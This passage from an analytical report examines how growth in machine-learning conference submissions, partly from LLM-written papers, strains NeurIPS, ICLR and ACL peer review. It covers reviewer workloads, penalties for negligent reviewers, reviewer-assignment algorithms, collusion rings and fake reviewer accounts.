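The audit is good evidence that LLMs wrote much of the text in many position papers. It can't show that those papers wouldn't have been submitted without LLMs, but the track's growth is some evidence of that. The track received 657 submissions in 2025, according to an update from its organisers, and 969 in 2026. If the 536 papers that the chairs scored from 2025 are typical of that year, the number of papers with default scores of 90% or more rose from about 80 to about 415, while the number with lower scores fell from about 580 to about 555. Heavily flagged papers would then account for all of the track's growth.

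Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* followed a similar pattern. The blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes a study by Gartenberg and colleagues, who ran Pangram on the journal's submissions. After ChatGPT appeared, total submissions rose by 42% while the number with little or no AI text fell. The researchers conclude that AI use drove the disproportionate increase.

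That conclusion is plausible but does not follow from the counts alone. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers a year, all human-written, and now receives 142, of which 60 are human-written and 82 contain AI text. Forty of the 82 may come from authors who would have written a paper anyway and now use LLMs. The counts would be the same whether LLMs made the 42 additional papers possible or those papers came from newcomers who would have submitted without LLMs and use them because everyone around them does.

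Position papers are also a poor guide to the main track. A position paper makes an argument and may need no experiments, so an LLM can do more of the work. The NeurIPS chairs attribute the high rate partly to features of the position paper track. The datasets track is probably closer to the main track, because most of its papers depend on data that someone had to collect and test.

In 2025, 5.6% of the datasets papers in the chairs' sample scored 50% or more. The same share of the main track would be about 1,200 papers. Even if none of them would have been written without an LLM, they would account for only 20% of that year's increase of 5,904 and 10% of the rise since 2020. Emi (2025) found that 9% of papers at ICLR later in the year had more than half AI text. The same share of the NeurIPS main track would be about 1,900 papers, or 16% of the rise since 2020.

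These calculations leave out papers that LLMs made possible in other ways. A student may have an LLM write the code for an experiment, then write up the results without it. Pangram would detect no AI text, although the paper might not exist without the LLM. Some papers with a smaller amount of AI text might also not have been submitted otherwise. Still, the low rate in the 2025 datasets sample makes it unlikely that papers written mostly by LLMs caused most of the rise up to that year.

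The same reasoning fails for 2026. In that year's datasets sample, 43.7% of papers scored 50% or more. The same share of the 30,709 main-track submissions would be about 13,400, more than the increase of 9,134 over 2025. LLM-written papers could therefore account for all of the 2026 increase or very little of it, depending on how many of their authors would have submitted anyway.

### Growth above the earlier trend

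Another approach ignores the text and asks how many papers NeurIPS would have received if growth had continued at an earlier pace. The answer depends heavily on which years serve as the baseline:

| Assumed pace | Growth per year | Papers expected in 2025 | Excess in the actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As from 2020 to 2023 | 9% | 14,700 | 6,800 |
| As from 2021 to 2023 | 16% | 16,700 | 4,900 |
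| As in 2024 | 27% | 19,900 | 1,700 |

AI's contribution looks much larger if the excess is taken to be 6,800 papers rather than 1,700. Moving the baseline's start from 2020 to 2021 changes the excess by almost 2,000 papers, only because submissions dipped slightly in 2021.

None of these numbers measures AI's share. The excess includes everything that changed after the baseline period, such as the arrival of people from other fields and the resubmission of papers rejected by a fast-growing ICLR or ICML. The 2024 baseline can also hide some of AI's effect, because authors were already using LLMs by then and any papers that LLMs had added are counted as "normal" growth.

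AI could also account for more than the excess, because growth might have slowed after 2023 without LLMs as the field matured. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know who submitted, how many papers each person wrote and how they wrote them. NeurIPS has the first two for every year in the table.

### Newcomers, AI tools and second-language authors

Machine learning was growing fast before LLMs could write a usable paragraph, which supports the view that newcomers and career incentives are the main cause. The low detector scores in the 2025 datasets track also support it. The timing supports blaming AI tools, since growth at NeurIPS sped up in 2024, 2025 and 2026 as the tools improved. ICLR's organisers write that much of the field's growth came before capable AI, but that the barrier to producing something that looks like a paper is now much lower.

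Job-market pressure and LLMs often combine to increase submissions. A doctoral student might want four papers before applying for jobs but have time to write only two. If an LLM saves enough time for a third, that paper can't sensibly be attributed to just one cause, because the student would not have written it without both.

Some of the additional papers may be good. Researchers with sound experiments but weak English once had to pay an editor, find a fluent co-author or spend weeks on the text, and some results probably went unpublished. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority showed signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. The estimate was 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom. According to MEXC, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science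 section, has noticed better English in papers from China and thinks language tools are the likely reason.

Easier writing helps these authors, but it removes a clue reviewers used to have about a paper's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues examined the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 and measured the complexity of the writing by word and sentence length. More complex writing was associated with higher review scores among papers without signs of LLM use, but with lower scores among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers now have to read further into each fluent paper to find out whether it is weak.

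## Finding reviewers and requiring authors to review

In 2025 the main track had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions, almost one per paper. They were overseen by 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. The number of reviewers per paper had risen since 2024, and NeurIPS had more trouble finding people to supervise reviewers than finding reviewers. At least a third of the reviewers had not been on the main track's list the year before.

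### The workload per reviewer

The average workload depends on three numbers:

reviews per reviewer = submissions × reviews per paper ÷ reviewers.

At three reviews per paper, each main-track reviewer in 2025 had about 3.2 papers to review. At four, the figure is 4.2.

If a review takes two hours, three reviews for every paper would take about 129,000 hours, or roughly 72 years of full-time work. That is a little over six hours per reviewer. The two-hour estimate leaves out the August discussions and is probably low for a nine-page paper with proofs or many experiments. At five hours a review, the total would be about 324,000 hours.

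The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs did not report how many reviews they received, but ICLR did for its 2026 conference, where 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. ICLR links these reviews to the 13,763 papers that received a decision, which would mean 5.5 reviews per paper. The total more likely includes reviews of papers that authors later withdrew, which would lower the average to about four. If NeurIPS papers also received four reviews each, NeurIPS reviewers had about the same load as ICLR's.

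The formula assumes that everyone on the list does the work. If a tenth of the NeurIPS reviewers had written nothing, the others would have had to write 3.5 reviews each instead of 3.2. The Position Paper track, which had its own reviewers, ran into this problem in 2025. It needed at least three reviews for each of the 496 papers left after withdrawals and desk rejections. More reviewers dropped out or stopped responding than the chairs had planned for, and NeurIPS had to find many emergency reviewers and missed its deadlines. The chairs also blamed the unfamiliar format and reviewers' uncertainty about what was expected of them.

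They concluded that the track should recruit more reviewers and assign more of them to each paper than it needs. This makes delays less likely but takes more of reviewers' time. A conference that assigns four reviewers to each paper to be sure of getting three reviews increases the average number of papers per reviewer by a third.

### Reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs

The 2024 numbers come from the fact sheet of NeurIPS (2024), which lists the main track separately:

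| Main track | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 15,671 | 21,575 | +38% |
| Reviewers | 13,640 | 20,518 | +50% |
| ACs | 1,393 | 1,663 | +19% |
| SACs | 195 | 199 | +2% |
| Reviews per reviewer, at three per paper | 3.4 | 3.2 | −8% |
| Submissions per AC | 11.2 | 13.0 | +15% |
| Submissions per SAC | 80 | 108 | +35% |

The average reviewer therefore had slightly less work in 2025 than in 2024. An AC had about two more papers, and so about five more reviews to read and check. To keep the 2024 ratios, NeurIPS would have needed about 255 more ACs and 70 more SACs.

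The fact sheet for the 2025 conference lists larger committee totals beside the main track's 21,575 submissions, which can cause confusion. The totals are 21,921 reviewers (excluding 641 ethics reviewers), 1,985 ACs and 240 SACs. They evidently include the Datasets and Benchmarks track, for which NeurIPS reports 2,680 reviewers, 281 ACs and 41 SACs. The SACs of the two tracks add up to exactly 240. The reviewers add up to 23,198, which is 1,277 more than the fact sheet's total, so more than a thousand people probably reviewed for both tracks. The ACs add up to 41 fewer than the fact sheet's total, which may include ACs from the Position Paper track, or NeurIPS may have counted the 41 datasets SACs twice.

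The datasets track had many more supervisors for its size than the main track. Its ACs had about 7 papers each and its SACs about 49, less than half the main track's 108. The two tracks recruited reviewers and ACs together in 2025 and then divided them. The number of datasets ACs grew by 38%, while submissions to that track grew by 10%.

SACs can concentrate on borderline cases and disagreements instead of reading every paper. But they had one week to discuss decisions with their ACs, or about 15 papers a day. Ten minutes on each of 108 papers would take 18 hours. Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that even the 2024 load of 80 papers was unreasonable, because few SACs could go through the content and reviews of so many, and expects them to rely more on the numerical scores as a result. Although the load per SAC rose a lot, each SAC supervised an average of 8.4 ACs in 2025,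 fewer than the roughly ten NeurIPS had planned for.

The program chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people handle papers. They had to take more area chairs from self-nominations, so more area chairs were doing the job at NeurIPS for the first time, though the program chairs did not say how many.

The main track had 6,878 more reviewers in 2025 than in 2024, so at least 34% of its 2025 reviewers had not reviewed for it the year before. If a fifth of the 2024 reviewers did not return, the share was 47%. Among ACs, at least 16% were new. Not all of these people were beginners, since some had worked for NeurIPS in earlier years or on the datasets track, and others had reviewed for ICML or ICLR. The numbers support the chairs' claim that the committee changed quickly, but they don't measure whether its judgment got worse, or by how much.

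### Invitations and self-nominations

NeurIPS begins by inviting people who have reviewed before. In 2025 it also let researchers put themselves forward, a system that Pascanu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025*, presented as a way to make recruitment more transparent and fair. Candidates for the role of reviewer should ideally meet several of these criteria:

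- They hold a PhD in a relevant field.
- They have published at least two first-author papers in the past five years at conferences or journals on a list of 20, including NeurIPS.
- Their first-author papers have at least ten citations.
- They have reviewed for a venue on the list at least twice in a row.
- They are an author of at least four peer-reviewed papers on relevant topics, and workshop papers count.

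Candidates whose background did not fit could explain in a text box why they were ready to review. The organisers warned that they might invite only a random selection of the eligible candidates. A random draw is fair to people the organisers don't know, but gives someone who meets all five criteria no advantage over someone who meets three.

The criteria for ACs were stricter. They included five papers as last author (usually the senior researcher) at major conferences in the past five years, ten papers in the candidate's area of expertise, two consecutive terms as an AC and five as a reviewer. Again, candidates did not have to meet them all. A first-time AC at NeurIPS could therefore be someone who had been an AC at ICML for years, or a senior researcher who had never been an AC.

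People who had already agreed to review could apply to become ACs. Pascanu and colleagues asked those they turned down to stay on as reviewers, because NeurIPS needed the most help with reviewing. The number of reviewers grew more than twice as fast as the number of ACs.

### Doctoral students as reviewers

A doctorate is only one of the five criteria, so a doctoral student can qualify. For example, a third-year student with two first-author papers at ICLR, ten citations and two workshop papers already meets three of the criteria, and will meet a fourth after reviewing for two consecutive years.

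NeurIPS does not report student reviewers separately, so it is unclear whether students wrote a larger share of the reviews in 2025. They probably did, because the supply of experienced researchers grows slowly and it would have been hard to find almost 7,000 additional reviewers in one year among professors and senior scientists alone.

Student reviewers are not necessarily worse. A student who has spent two years on one method may know its recent literature better than a professor who supervises ten projects, and may well notice when a paper omits a competing method. But the organisers of ICLR write that researchers at the very start of their careers may lack the expertise to recognise common mistakes in experimental design or to judge whether a finding is new and important.

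Students could learn this by reviewing alongside someone experienced, but the 2026 main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to correct a junior student's draft and submit it as their own. Students who review must therefore do so alone. The area chair can ask for improvements, but in 2025 the average area chair oversaw 13 papers and about 39 reviews.

### Reciprocal reviewers

NeurIPS could also draw on the reciprocal reviewers whom authors named on the submission form. It published no standard for these nominees in its call for papers, its FAQ for authors or its announcement of the new reviewing rules. In the call for papers, it asked all authors to help with reviewing "if asked to do so", and in the FAQ it explained how people with no publications could complete their profiles. A team of first-time authors could therefore submit a paper, and had to nominate one of its members.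 The organisers may have screened the nominees before assigning papers to them, but they did not describe how.

They also did not say how many nominees they called on. With 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers, there were at least 1,057 more nominations than nominees who reviewed, so some people must have been nominated for more than one paper, or some nominees did not review. Both are likely, because many reviewers came through ordinary invitations.

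Nominations may have added fewer reviewers than they seem to. Koniusz and colleagues note that many invited reviewers also submit papers, and nominating a co-author who has already agreed to review adds nobody. Nominees who would not otherwise have taken part are more likely to be inexperienced or unwilling.

At ICLR, the main gain in reviewers seems to have come in the first year of requiring authors to review. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compiles ICLR's committee sizes as an example of how parts of a checking system grow at different rates. When ICLR introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement for its 2025 conference, the reviewer list more than doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325, while submissions rose by 60%. The requirement did not cover ACs, whose number rose by only 32%. Gan and Gan point out that writing a report and reconciling conflicting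 reports may require different abilities, so more reviewers do not make up for a shortage of ACs.

A year later, submissions had risen by another 68%, but only 18,054 people wrote reviews. There were about 1.6 reviewers per submission in 2025 and 0.9 in 2026, though these figures are not quite comparable because the first counts people on the reviewer list and the second counts people who delivered reviews. In its first year, a reviewing requirement brings in qualified authors who had not been reviewing. After that, the conference depends on newly qualified authors, whose number may grow more slowly than submissions.

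NeurIPS faced the same difficulty in 2026. To keep the average load at 3.2 reviews with 30,709 submissions, it would have needed about 29,200 reviewers, 8,700 more than in 2025.

### Penalties for late and careless reviews

In May 2025 NeurIPS announced the Responsible Reviewing Initiative, which introduced two penalties for reviewers in the main and datasets tracks who were also authors. Koniusz and colleagues took the first from KDD, a data-mining conference, and the second from CVPR, the largest computer-vision conference.

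The first penalty was for late reviews. According to an email from NeurIPS to ACs, which a user posted on the forum CSPaper, a reviewer who missed the 2 July deadline would be notified, agree on a new date with the AC, and have until 22 July to finish. If a review was still missing then, the reviewer and their co-authors would lose access to the reviews of their own paper when the rebuttal period began on 24 July. They would regain access when the reviewer finished, or for the last two days of the period if the reviewer never did. In the worst case, they would have two days instead of seven to answer every criticism and run any new experiments.

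The second penalty was for gross negligence. ACs could flag reviews that were poor, extremely short, rude or possibly LLM-generated. They then explained the problem and asked the reviewer for a better version, as many times as necessary. At the meta-review stage, ACs rated every reviewer and identified any who had been grossly irresponsible. If the program chairs agreed, they could desk-reject all of that reviewer's own submissions. ACs were to be more lenient with emergency reviewers, meaning anyone recruited after 17 June.

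By July, NeurIPS no longer accepted lack of time or expertise as a reason for a missing or poor review. It had told reviewers to report such problems when they received their papers in late May. Those with exceptional circumstances could submit evidence until 5 July. Otherwise, the organisers advised area chairs to keep an unqualified reviewer on the paper, ask for a best effort with a low confidence score, and find another reviewer who knew the subject. Area chairs could seek up to five reviews per paper. If every paper had five, the average load would be 5.3 reviews instead of 3.2.

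This advice protected the schedule, because a weak review was available if the emergency reviewer failed to deliver. But this meant the organisers knowingly collected some reviews from people who had said they could not judge the paper, and authors still had to answer those reviews.

### Whether the threat worked

The program chairs reported 11 confirmed cases in which a co-author had been grossly negligent. They list these among decisions they had to reverse, so the number probably counts only papers that would otherwise have been accepted. If the affected papers had the usual 24.5% chance of acceptance, there would have been about 45 in total. CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers under its own rule in 2025.

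There may have been so few cases because the threat worked and almost everyone behaved, because ACs hesitated to report people, or because the chairs acted only on the clearest evidence. If just 1% of the main-track reviewers had been grossly negligent, there would have been 205 of them. The program chairs did not report how many reviews were late or very short in 2024 and in 2025, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart. They also did not say how many authors lost access to their reviews.

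The Position Paper track had serious trouble with missing reviews, and Koniusz and colleagues name only the other two tracks as taking part in the penalties. This is weak evidence that the penalties worked, because the position track was also new and had a different format and schedule.

The penalty for lateness probably had the wider effect. A missing review is easy to detect, and the penalty is mild enough to use often and ends as soon as the reviewer submits the review. It encourages reviewers to finish but not to write good reviews, because a reviewer about to lose access can avoid the penalty by submitting three short paragraphs on each paper.

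Desk-rejecting a reviewer's own papers was meant to cover poor-quality reviews, but it's too severe for ordinary bad ones. Zhong compares it to a felony charge in a legal system that has no lesser offences, and argues that only a few people would openly ignore instructions and leave indisputable evidence. A more typical poor reviewer asks for more experiments on every paper without saying which ones, or misunderstands a basic point and refuses to reconsider. No program chair would reject that person's papers for this.

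Neither penalty affects reviewers who have no submission that year. Those who expect their own paper to be rejected also have less to lose.

### Punishing co-authors

Both penalties also punish people who did nothing wrong. If a negligent reviewer has submitted five papers, each with four co-authors, up to 20 other people can lose a chance at publication. One of them may be a doctoral student who needs the paper to graduate and has submitted every review on time. The conference also loses a paper it had judged worth accepting.

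The defence is that co-authors can put pressure on a colleague that an area chair can't. Koniusz and colleagues describe each submission as a partnership in which authors receive reviews and owe reviews in return. A supervisor who learns that a student's reviews are overdue can ask the student about them, while an area chair may send several reminders to a stranger.

This works only if co-authors know about the problem in time. In 2025 the organisers planned to alert them when the rebuttal period began, after the 22 July cut-off. Co-authors also could not protect themselves by removing the person from the paper, because NeurIPS closed the author lists on 11 May, before anyone had received a paper to review.

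NeurIPS corrected part of this in 2026. It kept both penalties, but now tells each paper's authors soon after submission which of them are reviewers. It also extended the penalties to ACs. An AC whose meta-reviews are late loses access to the reviews of their own papers, as do their co-authors, and an AC who neglects the job badly enough can have their own papers desk-rejected. ACs were the part of the committee that had grown too slowly, so NeurIPS had good reason to want each of them to do the work, but penalizing them also risks discouraging people from volunteering for a job that is hard to fill.

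### Reviewers who don't want to review

Compulsory reviewing may also produce worse reviews. Zhong calls drafting every eligible author "a slow-acting poison". An author who contributed only a specialised component to a paper may be a poor judge of machine learning in general. People forced to review will want to protect their own submissions, and the easiest way is to do just enough to avoid a penalty. Zhong reports that the AI conference AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to do their best even on papers outside their area. In 2025, NeurIPS told its area chairs to ask much the same of unqualified reviewers.

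The argument is plausible, but Zhong presents it as a suspicion and does not compare drafted reviewers with volunteers. As a sign of dissatisfaction, the paper cites the datasets track's 2025 author survey, in which 25% of authors said review quality needed improvement. The survey had 851 respondents and no question about who had been drafted. Authors also complained about poor reviews long before conferences required anyone to write them.

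NeurIPS probably has the data to test Zhong's claim. It asked ACs to rate every reviewer in 2025, and it knows which reviewers accepted an ordinary invitation, which nominated themselves and which were named on a submission form. If reciprocal reviewers got lower ratings than invited reviewers with similar experience, that would support the claim.

Zhong accepts that a purely voluntary system would fail at this scale. If everyone could opt out without consequences, the remaining reviewers would be overwhelmed. The practical question is how to divide the reviewing.

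### The duty at ACL conferences

ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has tried several versions of requiring authors to review. From April 2024, at least one author of each submission had to volunteer to review. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) explains that some large laboratories named the same senior researcher as the volunteer on all their papers. At three reviews per paper, a laboratory that submits 12 papers needs 36 reviews. If its one volunteer reviews four papers, other people have to write the remaining 32 reviews.

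NeurIPS's written rules did not prohibit the same practice in 2025. Neither the call for papers nor the FAQ for authors limits how many submissions could name one person.

ACL's organisers first tried to make the reviewing duty proportional to the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025) set a minimum load for volunteers named on several submissions and let authors nominate an experienced colleague who was not an author. This proved complicated because people in a big laboratory may not know about all their colleagues' submissions, so they could not work out together how many reviews they owed.

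Since May 2025, ACL has instead been able to assign reviews to any qualified author, following CVPR's example. To qualify, an author needs two papers at the main ACL venues and at least one more in the ACL Anthology (the field's online archive of papers) or at a major AI or machine-learning venue. The organisers simulated the rule on data from the February cycle and estimated an average load of about four reviews. They require experience in their own field because reviewers from another community may judge papers by different standards. Unlike NeurIPS, ACL lets senior researchers work with a less experienced secondary reviewer.

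A highly irresponsible reviewer cannot submit papers to the next ACL cycle, and neither can their co-authors on those papers. Good reviewers get public recognition and may win free online registration for a conference. Missing a cycle is a lighter punishment than losing a NeurIPS acceptance, because ACL runs several cycles a year, so authors can try again within months.

ACL Rolling Review's *Author reviewing exemptions from July 2025 cycle* (2025) shows that the organisers meant to apply the rule strictly. They accepted parental leave, medical emergencies and certain other organising roles as reasons not to review, and considered lack of expertise case by case. They refused sabbaticals, holidays, exams, a new job, being a dean and being too busy. From October 2026, a new policy replaced these exemptions.

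### Papers without a qualified reviewer

Even a strict rule cannot get reviews from authors who aren't qualified to write them. ICLR had this problem in 2026, when a fifth of its submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. It desk-rejected a quarter of those submissions. The ones that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of other papers, which suggests acceptance rates of roughly 15% and 30%.

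The organisers add that about 15% of the papers in this group had a single author, and about 40% had authors who submitted more than one such paper. They expected the group to be much larger at ICLR 2027, where they have limited new authors to one submission each. They also found many excellent papers in the group.

These percentages do not fit ICLR's other totals. A quarter of the roughly 3,900 papers in the group is about 975, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections in all. The organisers probably calculated the percentages from a larger set that included papers they had removed before counting the valid ones.

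The group still used a lot of reviewers' time. If about 2,900 of these papers went to full review and received four reviews each, they required some 11,700 reviews, the work of about 2,800 reviewers at ICLR's average load. Their authors wrote none in return. ICLR would not have wanted reviews from many of them, so they did not necessarily refuse to help. In a field with many newcomers, experienced researchers have to review more papers than they submit, so a rule that authors supply only as many reviews as their own papers receive cannot cover the work.

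### Credit for reviewing

Zhong proposes to reward the people who do more than their share. Under this scheme, researchers would earn "OpenReview Points" for reviewing at any participating conference and spend them on privileges. The paper suggests these values as examples:

| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 | Skip an assigned reviewing duty | 5 |
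| Emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Award for outstanding reviewing (extra) | 3 | Request another expert reviewer for a disputed paper | 50 |
| | | Free conference registration | 100 |

Organisers could deduct a few points for a careless review, whereas desk rejection allows no lesser penalty. The paper's other reviewers would have to agree almost unanimously that the review was careless, the AC would confirm the decision, and the reviewer could appeal. Deducting a point by mistake would do far less harm than rejecting a paper by mistake.

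Reviewers would have to write five reviews to earn the right to skip four, so the system would mostly move work from one year to another. This could still improve quality, because people could review when they have time and rest in a year when they are submitting an important paper. The number of reviews would rise only if points attracted people who do not review now, such as researchers with no submission that year, who are not covered by reciprocal reviewing.

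Some of the point values would need adjusting. A researcher who wrote four ordinary reviews a year for each of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML would earn 12 points annually and wait more than eight years for free registration. Zhong also suggests a deposit of ten points per submission, which authors would get back if the paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt. For the 2025 main track, deposits would have totaled about 216,000 points, while three ordinary reviews of every paper would have earned reviewers only about 65,000. Authors would need points saved from other conferences, or the deposit would have to be much smaller.

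Zhong answers several objections. The rules would forbid people to sell points or give them away, so wealthy laboratories could not buy their way out of reviewing. Newcomers would start with some points and face lighter penalties at first. Points would expire so that they did not pile up and lose value. The scheme works best if several conferences accept the same points, which is a harder problem because, as Zhong concedes, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML rarely coordinate so closely.

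The proposal includes no experimental results. Zhong recommends starting with rewards that conferences already give, such as the free registration that NeurIPS offered to an estimated 1,900 people in 2025. Organisers would award free registration by points rather than by ACs' judgment, and could then compare the reviews with those of earlier years.

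## Matching papers to reviewers

In 2025 NeurIPS had eight days, from the end of bidding on 21 May to 29 May, to assign 21,575 papers to 20,518 reviewers. There were about 443 million possible paper-reviewer pairs. Software chooses the pairs by solving an optimisation problem, and area chairs correct individual mistakes afterwards.

### The assignment problem

The software gives each pair a score, *S*(*r*, *p*), which predicts how well reviewer *r* suits paper *p*. The score combines the text of the reviewer's past papers with the reviewer's bids. Let *x*(*r*, *p*) be 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not. The software then looks for the assignment that will

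maximise the sum of *S*(*r*, *p*) × *x*(*r*, *p*) over all pairs,

subject to three constraints:

- For each paper, the values of *x* add up to the number of reviewers it needs.
- For each reviewer, they add up to no more than the load limit.
- *x* is 0 for any pair with a conflict of interest.

Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, two people have a conflict of interest if they shared an institution or co-wrote a research article in the last three years. Family members, close friends, and doctoral students and their supervisors also have one.

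There are too many possible combinations of papers and reviewers to try them all. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* that the problem's structure lets linear programming, a standard method, find the best assignment efficiently.

The best total can still be bad for an individual paper. Suppose three papers need one review each and three reviewers can take one paper each, with these scores:

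| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Paper B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Paper C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The highest possible total is 1.9, with A going to Reviewer 1, B to Reviewer 2 and C to Reviewer 3, who knows almost nothing about C's subject. If Reviewers 1 and 3 swapped papers, the total would fall to 1.8, but no paper would have a score below 0.4. The software rejects the swap because A would lose 0.4 and C would gain only 0.3. Papers that match nobody well are most at risk of getting a poorly matched reviewer, since giving them a better one adds little to the total.

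OpenReview's documentation for its *OpenReview Matcher* describes two alternatives, FairFlow and FairIR, that require a minimum total score for each paper. With a minimum of 0.4, both would choose the swap. OpenReview's version of FairIR lowers the minimum if the search stalls, so it can't guarantee every paper a good match. Before 2024, NeurIPS used the plain maximum, according to a NeurIPS blog post by Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024).

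### Scores from past papers

OpenReview compares a submission with a reviewer's past papers using language models that turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. Papers on similar subjects should get similar lists. OpenReview recommends averaging the results of two models, SPECTER2 and SciNCL, and describes both in *Paper-reviewer affinity modeling for OpenReview*.

Both models learn from citations. SPECTER2 trains on sets of three papers: one paper, a second that it cites, and a third that the second cites but the first does not. The model learns to place the first two close together and the third further away. But authors often don't cite similar work, so SciNCL uses a paper's wider neighbourhood in the citation network instead of only its direct citations.

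Affinity scores between papers and reviewers range from 0 to 1. Reviewers can exclude old papers that no longer reflect their interests, and organisers can give some publications more weight, according to OpenReview's *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*. For conferences with more than 2,000 submissions (NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575), OpenReview's *Computing Affinity Scores and Conflicts for large venues* estimates at least 12 hours to compute the scores, three to upload them and three to process conflicts.

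OpenReview tested the models on data from *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023), in which researchers rated their own expertise on particular papers. Given two papers, a model had to pick the one the researcher knew more about, so random guessing would be right half the time. The recommended pair of models was right 91% of the time when the two ratings were far apart and 65% when they were close. An older system that compares full texts scored 84% and 64%, so the newer models are hardly better when the ratings are close.

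Any method that matches reviewers to submissions by their past papers has trouble with new topics. For example, if a submission tests whether a language model makes the same reasoning errors as people, the closest matches may be researchers who train language models and have never designed a psychology experiment. They match because their abstracts share many words with the submission, but they may not notice that the experiment lacks a control group. Better software won't solve this if the right experts are not on the reviewer list. The 2025 program chairs wrote that the existing pool may not be qualified for new topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle where expert communities are still forming.

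Reviewers with few publications give the software little to compare. Someone whose only paper is on medical images may know a lot about language models, but the score can't reflect it. People with no publications get no score, and OpenReview advises organisers to remove them or remind them to complete their profiles.

This also makes the workload uneven. In 2024 most NeurIPS reviewers got the maximum number of papers, while some got one or none. Xu and colleagues found that most reviewers with one paper or none had no past work on OpenReview or had not submitted bids. Recruiting newcomers therefore relieves experienced reviewers less than the average load suggests.

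### What bids add

A bid can show what a reviewer's publication record doesn't, such as a recent change of field. How much the bid counts depends on the scoring formula. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula based on NeurIPS 2016, which keeps the text score if the reviewer bid for the paper and halves it otherwise. A reviewer with a text score of 0.5 who bids therefore ranks above a better-qualified reviewer with 0.8 who doesn't, because the second score falls to 0.4.

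In 2024 NeurIPS added a reviewer's bid to the text score instead of multiplying the two. Reviewers could bid at five levels, from "Very Low" to "Very High", and the software converted each level to a number. The 2016 formula multiplied the bid and the text score, so a bid could not help a reviewer whose text score was zero. In 2024, some reviewers with no measurable similarity to a paper got it because they had bid "Very High". Most of the assigned reviewer-paper pairs had a "Very High" bid, and none had a negative one.

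Adding the scores helps newcomers, who can be assigned suitable papers before they have published on a subject. It also helps anyone who wants a particular paper for a dishonest reason.

### Collusion rings

In a collusion ring, authors who are also reviewers agree to bid for each other's papers and recommend them for acceptance. They hide any conflicts of interest that would lead the software to block the pairing. One friendly reviewer out of three or four can't guarantee acceptance, but can raise a borderline paper's score or argue for it in the discussion.

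Jecmen and colleagues tested whether organisers could find rings by looking for groups whose members bid heavily for each other's papers. They used two sets of bids, one from a 2021 conference with 526 papers and the other a partly artificial set modelled on NeurIPS 2016, with 2,446 papers. They inserted rings of various sizes, varied how many of each other's papers the members bid for, and ran existing fraud-detection algorithms.

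The detection algorithms did poorly. When ten colluders bid for all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. A list of ten names with that overlap would contain roughly five colluders and five innocent people. Rings that no algorithm detected could get their members assigned to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

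Detection is difficult partly because honest researchers in a small field also bid for each other's papers. A false accusation could ruin someone's reputation, so organisers cannot act on a suspicious pattern alone. The study was limited because nobody has reliable data on how real rings bid, and its algorithms did not use text scores, which might have revealed people bidding for papers far outside their field.

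The problem persists. AAAI, another large AI conference, received reports of coordinated bidding pacts for its 2027 meeting. In response, AAAI (2026) announced that its software would no longer let two people review each other's papers if both had bid for them. The rule blocks the simplest arrangement, but three people can avoid it if the first reviews the second's paper, the second the third's, and the third the first's. It will also separate some honest pairs, because two people can bid for each other's papers without colluding.

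NeurIPS relies partly on punishing colluders. Under its 2026 rules, they lose all the papers they have under review and their place in the reviewing system. NeurIPS may also inform their employers and other conferences.

### Fake reviewer accounts

A dishonest author can create a fake reviewer instead of colluding with a real one. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer and area-chair profiles with fake identities during investigations of several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025.

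The author signs up to review under a real researcher's identity, using that person's employer and publications but an email address the author controls. The organisers accept the apparently qualified candidate. The author then tries to get assigned their own paper, and the conflict check finds nothing because the system treats author and reviewer as two people. Some authors created several such profiles to improve their chances.

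Email checks did not stop them. Of the 94 addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so someone with access to one account could make an address that resembled a colleague's name.

This exposes a gap in the procedure that NeurIPS described for 2026. OpenReview automatically activates a new profile that has an institutional email address, but can take up to two weeks to check one that doesn't. Nearly all the fake profiles had institutional addresses. Shah and colleagues recommend checking instead that a reviewer controls the account that submitted their earlier papers. They also suggest having established researchers vouch for newcomers and looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline. OpenReview has adopted several of their recommendations.

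The 94 fakes that staff found are few for conferences of this size, but staff may have missed others. Many conferences import the previous year's reviewer list, so an undetected impostor may be invited back every year.

### Randomised assignment

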